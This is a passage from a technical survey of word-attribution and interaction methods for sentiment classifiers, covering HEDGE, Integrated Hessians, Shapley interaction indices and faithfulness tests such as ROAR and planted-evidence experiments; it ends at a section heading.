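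L-Shapley masks "wonderful" whenever it scores "great", so "great" always raises the output from 0 to 1 and scores 1. "Wonderful" scores 1 for the same reason. The two scores add up to 2, twice the output, whereas the correct Shapley values are ½ each. The paper's own example has the same structure, because "sucks" repeats the judgement of "not heartwarming" a sentence later.

### Building a hierarchy of phrases

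Hierarchical explanations score phrases of several lengths, so a reader can see both that "bad" is negative and that "not bad" is positive. Jin and colleagues argue that this requires phrase scores that are not just sums of word scores and that stay the same when the context changes. Their sampling and occlusion algorithm (SOC) works as follows:

1. Replace the N words around a phrase with words sampled from a language model.
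2. Measure how much the output changes when padding replaces the phrase.
3. Repeat with new samples and average the changes.

Input marginalization samples replacements for the word being scored, whereas SOC samples replacements for its neighbours. Sampling the neighbours helps when a synonym is nearby. If "wonderful" is next to "great" and half of the sampled contexts contain no other praise, "great" scores ½ instead of 0. But the experiments sampled only the N = 10 surrounding words, so a synonym two sentences away would usually stay in every sample and "great" would still score 0. Jin and colleagues suggest using Shapley values in step 2 when evidence outside the sampled region saturates the prediction.

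They compared phrase scores on SST-2 with the sentiment ratings that people had given the same phrases. The correlations were:

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Running the classifier on the phrase alone | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Leave-one-out, applied to the phrase | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| CD | 0.31 | 0.47 |

SOC clearly did best on BERT, but on the LSTM it was no better than simply running the classifier on the phrase.

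Jin and colleagues score the phrases of a given parse tree, or merge words upwards when no tree is available. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, work from the top down. Their method, HEDGE, starts with the whole text and repeatedly cuts a span in two where the interaction is weakest. For two adjacent spans a and b, the interaction is

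v(S ∪ {a, b}) − v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S ∪ {b}) + v(S),

where S is the set of neighbouring spans that are also present. HEDGE takes a weighted average of this quantity over all possible sets S, including the empty one. In "not a bad film", with the values from the table for "not bad", a cut before "film" has an interaction of 0 and a cut between "not" and "bad" has one of 2. HEDGE therefore removes "film" first and keeps "not a bad" together.

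The formula has the opposite effect on synonyms. If no neighbouring span contains praise, the interaction between "great" and "wonderful" is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. This is lower than the 0 for unrelated words, so HEDGE separates them early. Its hierarchy groups words that depend on each other rather than words that can replace each other, which makes it unsuitable for finding groups of synonyms.

To score a span, HEDGE runs the classifier on that span alone and subtracts the highest probability of any other class from that of the predicted class. Redundant words thus keep their full scores. The following table shows how the score of "great" depends on the position of "wonderful" when either word is enough:

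| Method | "wonderful" next to "great" | "wonderful" two sentences away |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |
| L-Shapley | ½ | 1 |
| SOC, if half of the contexts contain other praise | ½ | 0 |
| HEDGE | 1 | 1 |

On IMDB reviews, deleting the 20% of words that HEDGE ranked highest lowered BERT's probability for the predicted class by 0.411, compared with 0.355 for sampled Shapley values and 0.335 for leave-one-out. On SST, where texts are shorter, the gap between HEDGE and leave-one-out was smaller (0.479 and 0.464). Leave-one-out sometimes did better when the test deleted only a few words. Redundancy may explain part of this pattern, because HEDGE can rank several synonyms highly and the test then deletes them together.

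HEDGE considers only adjacent spans. According to *PE* (2024), a later method called HE can also combine words that are not adjacent, but it is slow. More recent work often takes its phrases from grammar or from the analyst:

- *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games* (2025) treats words as voters whose votes combine into the sentiment of phrases and then of the sentence.
- *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes SyntaxShap, which forms groups of words along a sentence's grammatical tree, and MExGen, which can score sentences, phrases or words. Both explain generated text instead of sentiment labels.
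- *Shapley in Context* (2026) allows either single words or phrases such as "the company reported" to be the units in an explanation of financial sentiment.

Grammar helps with "not bad", but a sentence's tree cannot connect two synonyms in different sentences.

### Removing grammatical phrases

Buckmann and Hill (2024), in *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers*, compared removing single words with removing whole phrases. Their classifier is a logistic regression on embeddings from Llama 2, a language model. To score a word, they deleted it and measured how far the text's embedding moved relative to the boundary between the classes. They also labelled the sentiment of words and phrases by hand in 30 sentences of financial news.

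The classifier generally gave high scores to the words marked as important, but some credit "leaked" to other words in the same phrases. Buckmann and Hill think this is probably because deleting one word can leave an ungrammatical phrase. For example, deleting "very" from "a very strong quarter" leaves normal English, but deleting "quarter" does not, and the embedding may change for that reason alone.

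They therefore used a parser to remove complete grammatical units. The rank correlation between the classifier's scores and the first annotator's rose from 0.31 for words to 0.66 for phrases. However, the phrase scores varied about 30% more between classifiers trained on different samples. The two correlations also cover different sets of items, and the researchers warn that phrase scores are hard to label and interpret. Some removals left text that made no sense or was about a different subject. The increase is promising, but the study was small and the increase does not measure how much credit words share.

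Comparing an explanation with human judgments can show that it is plausible and reveal obvious faults, such as high scores for punctuation, but it does not show that the explanation is faithful to the classifier. Scores from a sentiment lexicon could agree well with annotators even though they are computed without the classifier. A faithful explanation has to disagree with people when the classifier processes a phrase differently than they do. In one of HEDGE's examples, an LSTM misclassified a positive review because it did not capture the combination "not a bad" and responded to "bad". A method that gave the phrase a positive score, as a person would, would hide this error.

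HEDGE's developers asked nine people to guess the predictions of two classifiers, an LSTM and BERT, from the highest-scoring words or phrases in 100 IMDB reviews. Their guesses matched 89% of the LSTM's predictions but only 75% of BERT's, although BERT was more accurate on these reviews (97% compared with 87%). The developers suggest that this reflects a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But BERT may also have relied on combinations of more than five words, the test's limit for each explanation.

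## Measuring overlap as an interaction between words

In the two-word example, "great" and "wonderful" have Shapley values of ½ each, just as they would if the classifier needed both words. The interaction, which HEDGE uses to decide where to cut a text, tells the two cases apart. For two words, it is

v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither),

which is −1 if either word is enough, 1 if the classifier needs both and 0 if the effects simply add.

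The same four terms can be grouped as

[v(both) − v(second)] − [v(first) − v(neither)],

which is the first word's leave-one-out score minus its score when it stands alone. For "great", this is 0 − 1 = −1. The two scores disagree about redundant words, and the interaction is the size of their disagreement.

Like redundancy, the interaction depends on whether it is measured in the logit or the probability, and on the rest of the text. For "fun" and "heartbreaking", it is 0 in the logit and −0.41 in the probability. If other words have already lowered the logit to −4, the interaction in the probability is +0.36.

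### What the sign means

A negative interaction indicates redundancy only between words that raise the output. Suppose the output is the score for positive sentiment, "terrible" and "awful" each lower it from 0 to −1, and the two together lower it no further. Their interaction is

−1 − (−1) − (−1) + 0 = +1,

although they are just as redundant as "great" and "wonderful". If the output were the score for negative sentiment, all the values would change sign and the interaction would be −1.

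Whether two words are redundant depends on how their interaction compares with their separate effects. If both words push the output in the same direction, they are redundant when the interaction has the opposite sign and reinforce each other when it has the same sign. An interaction with the opposite sign can also be large enough to reverse the words' meaning, as when two negative words form a positive phrase. This has happened if the sum of the separate effects and the interaction has the opposite sign to the separate effects.

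### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, measure interactions by applying integrated gradients twice. The score that integrated gradients give to input i is itself a function of all the inputs, so the method can also divide that score among them. The share of input j is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²F(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

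for two different inputs. The second derivative ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ is the rate at which the slope for one input changes as the other increases, and the table of all such derivatives is called the Hessian. For a word, one adds up the values for its embedding dimensions, as with integrated gradients.

The method inherits completeness from integrated gradients:

Σᵢ Σⱼ Γᵢⱼ = F(x) − F(x′).

Each pair appears twice in this sum, as the equal terms Γᵢⱼ and Γⱼᵢ. A word's main effect, Γᵢᵢ, is its integrated gradients value minus its interactions with all other words.

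The second derivative at the input, like the plain gradient, is 0 where the output has levelled off, so the method integrates from the baseline instead of using the input alone.

Networks built from ReLUs need one more step. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is 0 everywhere except at the bend, where it doesn't exist. In the two-word example, min(1, x₁ + x₂), the formula would find no interaction at all, and the scores would add up to 1.69 instead of 1. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation, the softplus function:

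softplus(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + exp(βz)).

Here the constant β sets how sharp the bend is and is unrelated to the β in the integral. (The paper prints −βz in the exponent, which would mirror the curve.) The replacement requires no retraining. As β grows, Γ₁₂ in the two-word example approaches −0.17. The interaction is counted twice, which gives −0.35, and each word has a main effect of 0.67, so the total is 1 apart from rounding. The sign is correct, but the interaction is much smaller in magnitude than the −1 from the definition because the method follows a line between baseline and input instead of comparing whole words.

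### Repeated criticism in a trained transformer

Janizek and colleagues applied the method to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, after training it on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank for three passes through the data. It reached a validation accuracy of 0.907. DistilBERT already uses a smooth function instead of the ReLU, so they did not need the softplus step. They used the embedding of the padding token as the baseline.

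To show saturation, they added negative adjectives to a short sentence:

| Sentence | Confidence in "negative" |
|---|---|
| "a bad movie" | 0.9981 |
| "a bad, terrible movie" | 0.9983 |
| "a bad, terrible, awful movie" | 0.9984 |
| "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie" | 0.9984 |

The adjectives interacted positively with one another, more strongly as their number grew, but each interacted negatively with "movie". Janizek and colleagues explain that the scores must add up to an output that hardly changes as adjectives are added, so each word gets less than it would alone.

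On the log-odds scale, which has no upper limit, the three further adjectives raise the confidence only from about 6.3 to 6.4. DistilBERT's earlier layers have therefore levelled off too, so the pattern is not due solely to the final softmax, where a probability near 1 cannot rise much. This is some of the clearest evidence that a trained sentiment classifier treats synonyms as redundant. Ruling out that "terrible" is simply a weak word for this classifier would also require running it on "a terrible movie".

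The study also found interactions that reflect phrases. DistilBERT classified "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A convolutional network with an accuracy of 0.82 classified the same sentence as negative with 97.6% confidence, and most of its interactions were negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad". In "painfully funny", "painfully" had a negative score of its own but a large positive interaction with "funny".

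Other interactions were harder to understand. "A" and "good" interacted negatively in one sentence, and "this" and "english" interacted positively in another. Janizek and colleagues suggest that the training data may be too limited, or that the classifier combines more than two words at a time. All these results are examples, and the correct interactions are unknown.

Simulated data provide a stricter test because the interactions are known. When the outcome was a sum of products of two inputs, the method ranked the interactions within single predictions almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.991. When the outcome was built from maxima and minima, the correlation was only 0.313. This was the best result of the methods tested, ahead of 0.271 for the Shapley interaction index. But a maximum can make two words redundant, so the rankings are least reliable for the interactions that matter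 here. Both correlations come from small networks with five numeric inputs and may not hold for text.

### Dividing credit between words and pairs

The interaction between two words can depend on which other words are in the text. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if the text contains "great", "wonderful" or "funny", and 0 otherwise. The interaction between "great" and "wonderful" is then −1 when "funny" is absent and 0 when it is present. The methods that extend Shapley values to pairs average the interaction over these contexts, but they differ in how they weight each context.

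The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999, measures how much one word's Shapley value changes when another word goes from always absent to always present. "Great" has a Shapley value of ½ when "wonderful" is absent, because it shares the credit with "funny", and 0 when "wonderful" is always present, so the interaction is −½. Single words keep their ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to the whole output, so adding the interactions makes the total wrong unless they cancel. According to *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019), this lack of efficiency can exaggerate interactions or give them seemingly incorrect signs.

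The Shapley-Taylor index restores efficiency. If pairs are the largest sets considered, a single word's score is the effect it has alone. A pair's score is its interaction when the words that come before both members are present, averaged over all orders. "Great" or "wonderful" comes first in two thirds of the orders, and the interaction between them is then −1. "Funny" comes first in the rest, and the interaction is then 0. The pair therefore scores −⅔. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) explains that the scores add up to the output in every order, so their averages do too.

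Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from the regression behind KernelSHAP. They add a term for each pair and choose the scores that minimise

Σ μ(S) · [v(S) − (scores of all words and pairs within S)]²,

where μ(S) is KernelSHAP's weight for the subset S. The fit must again be exact for the empty and the full text.

*Joint Shapley Values* (Harris, Pymar and Rowat, 2021) adds words one or two at a time. At each step, every remaining word and every remaining pair is equally likely to be added next, and whichever is added gets the credit for the change in output. With three interchangeable words, there are six possible first additions, three single words and three pairs. Whichever comes first gets the full credit of 1, so every word and every pair scores ⅙.

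| Method | Each word | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.33 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1.00 | −0.67 | 1.00 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.83 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| Joint Shapley | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

Joint Shapley values are positive for pairs because they measure what a pair contributes together rather than how its words affect each other. Harris and colleagues defend this with the example of a pair that adds nothing to any text although each of its words does. An interaction index gives such a pair a negative score, whereas its joint value is 0. But joint values cannot reveal redundancy. With only two words, they are ⅓ for each word and ⅓ for the pair, whether either word alone is enough or the classifier needs both.

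Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap differ in which partial texts they describe well. The scores within a subset should add up to the classifier's output on that subset, which is 1 for any one or two of the words. Shapley-Taylor gives the correct 1 for one word but 1.33 for two. Faith-Shap gives 0.83 and 1.17, which halves the total squared error. Tsai and colleagues argue that Shapley-Taylor neglects single words by ignoring how they act in longer texts. However, its single-word scores have a simpler meaning, because each is the classifier's output on that word alone.

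Sarpong and Commey describe Integrated Hessians as a continuous analogue of Shapley-Taylor, but the two methods give different numbers in the two-word example. Shapley-Taylor scores each word 1 and the pair −1.

### When the weights decide the sign

One of Tsai and colleagues' examples, restated for text, has 11 words of praise. One word alone has no effect. When s words are present, and s is at least 2, the output is s minus 0.1 for each pair of them. The interaction between two of the words is 1.9 if no others are present, −1.1 if one other is present, and −0.1 if two or more others are present.

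| Method | Weight of the text without other words | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 18% | 0.10 |
| Shapley interaction index | 10% | 0.00 |
| Faith-Shap | 4.5% | −0.09 |

Tsai and colleagues prefer the negative result because each additional word adds less than the one before. But all three numbers are correct averages of the same interactions, so the disagreement is about which contexts should count. For a review, it seems reasonable to give little weight to texts with nearly every word deleted.

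Faith-Shap's weights have a cost when many words are interchangeable, because two synonyms interact only when no other synonym is present. The more synonyms a review contains, the rarer that context becomes:

| Interchangeable words | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | −0.50 | −0.67 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.25 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
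| 10 | −0.11 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

Synonyms reduce the size of one another's interactions, just as they reduce one another's Shapley values. Two words can have an interaction of only −0.05 even when eight others could replace either of them, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the two hardly overlap.

### The same reviews under different indices

Tsai and colleagues explained a BERT classifier that read the first two sentences of IMDB reviews and had an accuracy of 82%. They removed words by deleting them, and the output was the probability of positive sentiment. In three reviews, two words with negative Faith-Shap scores had a strong positive interaction:

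| Words | First word | Second word | Interaction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "never", "forgot" | −0.163 | −0.254 | 0.818 | 0.401 |
| "appalling", "waste" | −0.251 | −0.345 | 0.257 | −0.339 |
| "headache", "instead" | −0.205 | −0.321 | 0.252 | −0.274 |

The sum is Faith-Shap's estimate of the two words' combined effect without the rest of the text. "Never forgot" becomes positive, so the classifier has learned the phrase. "Appalling waste" stays negative and has about the same effect as "waste" alone, as expected of redundant words. The interaction has the same sign in all three cases, so interpreting it requires the other numbers.

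The exact values are uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, the interaction is 0.357 for "appalling waste" and 0.396 for "headache" and "instead". Neither value would make the sum positive.

The indices also rank the pairs in a review differently. The review with "appalling waste" begins "Truly appalling waste of space", and goes on to describe how the writer and a friend tried to watch the film but switched it off. These are its three strongest interactions under each index:

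| Rank | Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "appalling", "waste" (0.257) | "appalling", "waste" (0.298) | "tried", "watch" (−0.365) |
| 2 | "waste", "tried" (0.167) | "Truly", "waste" (−0.296) | "appalling", "waste" (0.293) |
| 3 | "Truly", "waste" (−0.118) | "switch", "it" (−0.248) | "tried", "waste" (0.259) |

Some of this disagreement is probably noise. The text has 29 words, which make 406 pairs, and Tsai and colleagues estimated the scores from 4,000 samples. For Faith-Shap they also used an L1 penalty, which shrinks the scores and sets many to 0.

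The largest Integrated Hessians scores in these reviews were for punctuation and for words paired with themselves, such as "the" with "the". Janizek and colleagues' examples showed sensible phrases instead, though their plots left out main effects. Tsai and colleagues were also testing a competitor of their own method.

Harris and colleagues calculated joint Shapley values for a small network trained on Rotten Tomatoes reviews. Its inputs recorded which of 1,004 words a review contained, but not their order, and the network was about 76% accurate. In a review containing the phrase "won't be disappointed", "disappointed" scored −2 × 10⁻⁵ alone and +6 × 10⁻⁸ together with "won't". The values are tiny because more than 500,000 words and pairs share the output.

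They describe the positive value of "and" with "both" as an enhancement of two positive words. But this value does not show that either word strengthens the other, because two words whose effects simply add would also have a positive joint value.

### The cost of pairs and larger sets

Measuring the interaction of every pair of words in a 120-word review once, with all other words present, takes 7,261 runs of the classifier: one on the full text, 120 with one word missing and 7,140 with two missing. Measurements in that single context would miss any redundancy among three or more words. Averaging over contexts takes many more runs.

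For 15-word texts from IMDB reviews, which have 105 pairs, Tsai and colleagues counted the runs needed to bring the average squared error of the interactions below 0.001:

| Method | Runs of the classifier |
|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 887 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2,781 |
| Shapley interaction index | 3,960 |

An error of that size corresponds to about 0.03 per interaction, small enough to identify "appalling waste" but too large to rank the weaker pairs. Testing every subset of 15 words would take 32,768 runs.

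Integrated Hessians use derivatives instead of deletions, and graphics processors can compute the derivatives in parallel. Janizek and colleagues found that Integrated Hessians were slower than other methods for few inputs but faster for many. They estimated that with 500 inputs, even approximating the Shapley interaction index for 1,000 predictions would take 1,000 hours.

Sparse methods need fewer runs because they assume that only a few interactions matter. Faith-Shap uses an L1 penalty for this purpose. On artificial functions of 70 variables with 30 terms, it gave more accurate estimates than the other two indices for the same number of runs.

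This assumption suits phrases better than synonyms. If a classifier needs all of ten words, a single product, x₁x₂…x₁₀, describes its output. If any one of the ten is enough, the output is

1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − x₁₀),

and multiplying this out gives 1,023 terms, one for every non-empty set of the words. All the terms have the same size, with a plus sign for sets with an odd number of words and a minus sign for the others. A method that retains only a few of them would describe ten synonyms badly, whereas treating the synonyms as one group needs only a single term.

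### One score per word or scores with interactions

The main argument for reporting interactions is that single scores don't show whether the prediction depends on having both words. If "great" and "wonderful" score ½ each, an interaction of −1 means that deleting one of them wouldn't change the prediction, and an interaction of +1 means that it would.

However, interactions add many numbers and are easy to misread. A 15-word text has 15 word scores but 105 pairwise interactions. A positive interaction between two insults looks like praise to anyone who doesn't know the rule about signs. The word scores also change once pairs have their own scores. In the three-word example, "great" has a Shapley value of 0.33, but its score rises to 0.83 or 1.00 when interactions are included. Reading these higher scores without the negative interactions would overstate every word's contribution.

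Harris and colleagues recommend calculating single scores first, then scores for pairs to find strong joint effects, and scores for larger sets only to answer specific questions. This order is sensible for sentiment classifiers too, provided the scores for pairs come from an interaction index and not joint values. A developer could calculate interactions only among the words relevant to a particular question. For example, the six words of praise in a review form 15 pairs. If several of these interactions suggest redundancy, deleting all six words together shows how much they contribute as a group.

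It is still unclear whether interactions are useful to people in practice. Janizek, Tsai, Harris and their colleagues support their methods with proofs, simulations and selected examples, but none of them tested whether interactions help readers predict a classifier's behaviour.

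## Testing whether credit was assigned correctly

No one knows the correct relevance scores for the words of a real review, so researchers test attribution methods indirectly. They delete high-scoring words, retrain the classifier without them, add evidence that the classifier has to use, or swap in synonyms to see whether the scores change. Redundant words complicate most of these tests, and some tests avoid this by excluding them.

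### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes words in order of their scores, highest first, and measures how quickly the classifier's output falls. A fast fall counts in the method's favour. In "great film, wonderful cast", where either "great" or "wonderful" is enough for an output of 1, integrated gradients gives the two words ½ each. Deleting one of them leaves the output at 1, so after one deletion these sensible scores look no better than random ones. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that the test wrongly treats the first of the two words deleted as useless.

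The result can also depend on when the test stops. In the earlier dilution example, three synonyms together add 0.9 to the output and "funny" adds 0.4. The following table shows the remaining output under two rankings of these words.

| Words deleted | Synonyms first | "funny" first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking that starts with "funny" does better if the test stops after one or two deletions and worse if it stops after three. Its average over all four deletions is also lower (0.675 compared with 0.75), even though the synonyms account for more than two thirds of the output.

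Leave-one-out ranks words by how much deleting each one lowers the output, so no other method can lower it more with a single deletion. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) used leave-one-out as the benchmark for an LSTM on SST in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*. They deleted up to three words per sentence and scaled the loss of accuracy so that random deletion scored 0% and leave-one-out scored 100%. In correctly classified sentences, LRP scored 97%, contextual decomposition 92%, gradient times input 66% and squared gradients 35%.

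These figures partly measure how closely each method resembles leave-one-out. If a sentence contains two interchangeable words of praise, leave-one-out gives both a score of 0. A method that credits both would do worse on the first deletion and could do better than leave-one-out only on the second.

### Removing words and retraining

Deletion can also change the output simply by making a text unnatural. ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues introduced for images in 2019, avoids this by training new classifiers on the altered inputs. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text:

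1. Train a classifier and score the words of every text in the dataset.
2. Replace the top 10% of each text's words with mask tokens, which keep the text's length the same. Make further versions with the top 20%, 30% and so on up to 90% masked.
3. Train a new classifier on each version and measure its performance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with randomly chosen words. If masking the high-scoring words lowers performance significantly more than random masking, the scores are faithful to some degree.

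Their example is "The movie is great. I really liked it.", which has ten tokens including the full stops. Masking 10% of the tokens hides "great", and masking 20% also hides "movie". The second sentence still reveals the sentiment, so a retrained classifier can perform as well as before, even though "great" was a good word to mask. So when performance stays as high as with random masking, ROAR cannot distinguish wrong scores from a redundant dataset.

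Madsen and colleagues propose Recursive ROAR as a remedy, which recalculates the scores after every retraining. Once "great" is masked, the new classifier has to rely on something else, such as "liked". A faithful method will now give "liked" a high score, and the procedure masks it in the next round while keeping the earlier words masked.

Madsen and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 16 inputs,

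x = az/10 + dη + ε/10,

where the class is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and η and ε are noise. The vectors a and d are fixed, and only the first four entries of a differ from zero. Only the first four inputs therefore contain information about z, and the researchers describe them as mutually redundant. The ideal procedure removes these four before any others. With the weights of a linear model as scores, Recursive ROAR produced the same performance curve as the ideal order, while ordinary ROAR did worse. This shows that recalculating the scores can uncover redundant inputs one after another, though only for one kind of score on one simple problem.

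### Recursive ROAR on film reviews

The main study compared four sets of scores: attention weights, the L2 norm of the gradient, gradient times input, and integrated gradients. It covered eight datasets and two classifiers, an LSTM with attention and the transformer RoBERTa. The datasets were SST, IMDB, two sets of hospital records, one set of sentence pairs and three sets of artificial questions. Madsen and colleagues trained every classifier with five random seeds and summarised each performance curve as

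RACU = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and the floor),

where the floor is the performance with every word masked. A method scores 100% if performance drops to the floor at once and 0% if it does no better than random masking. These are the results for the two sets of film reviews, in per cent:

| Scores | SST, LSTM | SST, RoBERTa | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, RoBERTa |
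|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 15.7 | – | 29.8 | – |
| Gradient | 7.6 | 26.1 | 3.1 | 25.4 |
| Gradient × input | 28.0 | 18.6 | 28.4 | 16.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 37.8 | 32.9 | 32.5 | 35.1 |

Integrated gradients came first in every column. Its lead is clear for RoBERTa, but for the LSTM its confidence intervals overlap the runner-up's. It did much worse on other tasks, scoring −27.9% for RoBERTa on one set of artificial questions, so Madsen and colleagues do not recommend any one method in general.

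The size of the steps matters when words are redundant. An average IMDB review has 181 tokens, so each step masks about 18 of them before the scores are recalculated. When the researchers instead masked one token at a time, stopping at ten, integrated gradients became the worst method for the LSTM on IMDB. They consider their general conclusions unchanged, but this reverses the finding for anyone choosing a method for film reviews. Ten tokens are about 6% of a review, so integrated gradients may be poor at picking the very top words but still good at separating the most important tenth from the rest.

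Retraining also introduces an error. The scores explain the correct label, so "bad" tends to be masked in negative reviews and left in positive ones. A retrained classifier can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review, which may improve its performance. According to Madsen and colleagues, this leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more. It appeared mostly in the artificial questions.

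### The objection to retraining

Zhou and colleagues object that ROAR can make correct scores look wrong, because a retrained classifier may reach the same accuracy with different inputs. The earlier linear classifier puts all its weight on "gem", so the correct scores are 1.2 for "gem" and 0 for "hidden". Masking "gem" throughout the dataset and retraining produces a classifier that uses "hidden" and is just as accurate, so the correct scores appear wrong.

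Recursive ROAR answers part of this objection, because it masks "hidden" in the next round and accuracy then falls. But scores that wrongly credited "hidden" first and "gem" second would produce the same curve. The test measures how well a method explains a series of classifiers, only the first of which is in use. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their test evaluates a type of classifier on a task and cannot evaluate a particular trained classifier.

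Recursion also penalizes a method only slightly for how it divides credit among redundant words. In the two-word example, a method that gives "great" 1 and "wonderful" 0 masks "great" in the first round and "wonderful" in the second, so the initial 0 delays masking "wonderful" by only one round. Leave-one-out does worse because it gives both words 0, so neither stands out from "film" and "cast" until the procedure happens to mask "great" or "wonderful".

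Developers who fine-tune a classifier on masked texts, as described earlier, can test the classifier they actually use without retraining it. When one redundant word is masked, another can still support the prediction, so they have to recalculate the scores after each step or mask such words together.

### Planted evidence

Researchers can find out which words deserve credit by changing a dataset so that only certain words predict the label. Zhou and colleagues gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A classifier can do better than chance only by using the articles. The articles F should therefore receive nearly all of the credit, which the researchers measured as

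share(F) = Σ |sᵢ| over the words in F / Σ |sᵢ| over all words,

where sᵢ is the score of word i. An LSTM with attention reached an accuracy above 97%, but the articles received only 8.6% of its attention, although they made up 7.9% of the words. Over 11 training runs the average was 10.3%. Attention weights are thus a poor guide to what this classifier used.

Rationale models, which select some words of a text and pass only those to a classifier, did better. In all but one setting, they selected the articles almost perfectly. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label, and those in the other half were randomly set to all "a" or all "the". The models then selected some of the uninformative articles too. Words can therefore get undeserved credit for resembling words that matter.

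The evidence in these reviews is redundant because every article in a review reveals the same label. But the share adds up the scores of all the articles, much like a group score, so it measures how much credit goes to irrelevant words, not whether the rest is divided sensibly among the articles.

Random labels are essential to this design. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier test in which pictures of dogs and birds had backgrounds that matched the animal perfectly. A classifier trained on them was accurate with the animal alone and with the background alone, so one could not conclude that the background deserved all the credit. To control such overlap, they keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise. When r is at least ½, a classifier that uses only the genuine evidence then has an accuracy of at most r.

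Using Shapley values for accuracy, they calculate that the planted evidence in a nearly perfect classifier should receive a share of at least

1.5 − r.

This is 1 for random labels, 0.7 for r = 0.8, and 0.5 for r = 1, where planted and genuine evidence can be fully redundant. This version of the experiment comes close to testing shared credit against a known answer, but Zhou and colleagues ran it only on photographs of birds. When the planted evidence was a watermark, its share under SHAP, a family of estimators for Shapley values, fell as r rose. With other alterations, such as blurring, even SHAP didn't follow the expected pattern.

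Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted invented tokens in SST-2, IMDB and a set of toxic comments. They used three rules:

- One token determines the label.
- One token determines the label, but only if a second special token is also present.
- The order of two tokens determines the label.

Researchers added enough altered texts to make each dataset 20% larger and checked that the classifiers, an LSTM and BERT, had learned the rules. On texts with planted tokens, these classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained on the original data were right half the time. A method's precision is the share of the planted tokens that it ranks at the top. If a rule uses two tokens and only one of them is among the two highest scores, the precision is 0.5.

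Some of the most popular versions of the methods did badly even on simple rules, while one that others had judged too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. In one SST-2 sentence, the gradient's L2 norm gave the name "eastwood" the highest score of any word, while gradient times input and LIME both gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the method.

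None of the three rules contains interchangeable tokens, and in two of them the tokens work only together. Some overlap arises by accident when a planted token agrees with the sentiment of the review around it. Bastings and colleagues got very similar results when the token always contradicted the review's original label, so this overlap probably mattered little. A test of how methods treat redundancy would need to plant two tokens, either of which is enough to determine the label, and then check that deleting one leaves the prediction unchanged while deleting both changes it.

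### Arithmetic with a known answer

Arras and colleagues tested explanations of an LSTM on a task where the correct relevance scores are even clearer. The network reads a sequence of number pairs. Two of the pairs have a number in first place, and the network must output the sum or the difference of those two numbers. The other pairs have a number only in second place, which the network should ignore. If the output is the first relevant number minus the second, the correct scores are the first number, the negative of the second, and 0 for everything else.

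On addition, gradient times input, leave-one-out, contextual decomposition and the LRP rule that gives a gate no relevance were all almost perfect. Three other LRP rules for gates failed even there. Subtraction, which requires the network to remember which number came first, separated the four good methods:

| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of relevance on the two numbers |
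|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| Gradient × input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% |
| LRP | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49% |

Each figure is an average over 50 trained networks. Leave-one-out probably failed because every training sequence contained two relevant numbers, so removing one produced a sequence unlike any the networks were trained on. Arras and colleagues suspect that contextual decomposition failed because of saturated gates. The method had done well in their deletion test on SST, so a good result on that test does not guarantee correct scores elsewhere.

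The two numbers are independent and their effects add, so the correct scores are unambiguous. For the same reason, the task contains no correlated or redundant evidence, and a method that passes it could still divide credit badly between "great" and "wonderful".

### Intervening inside a language model

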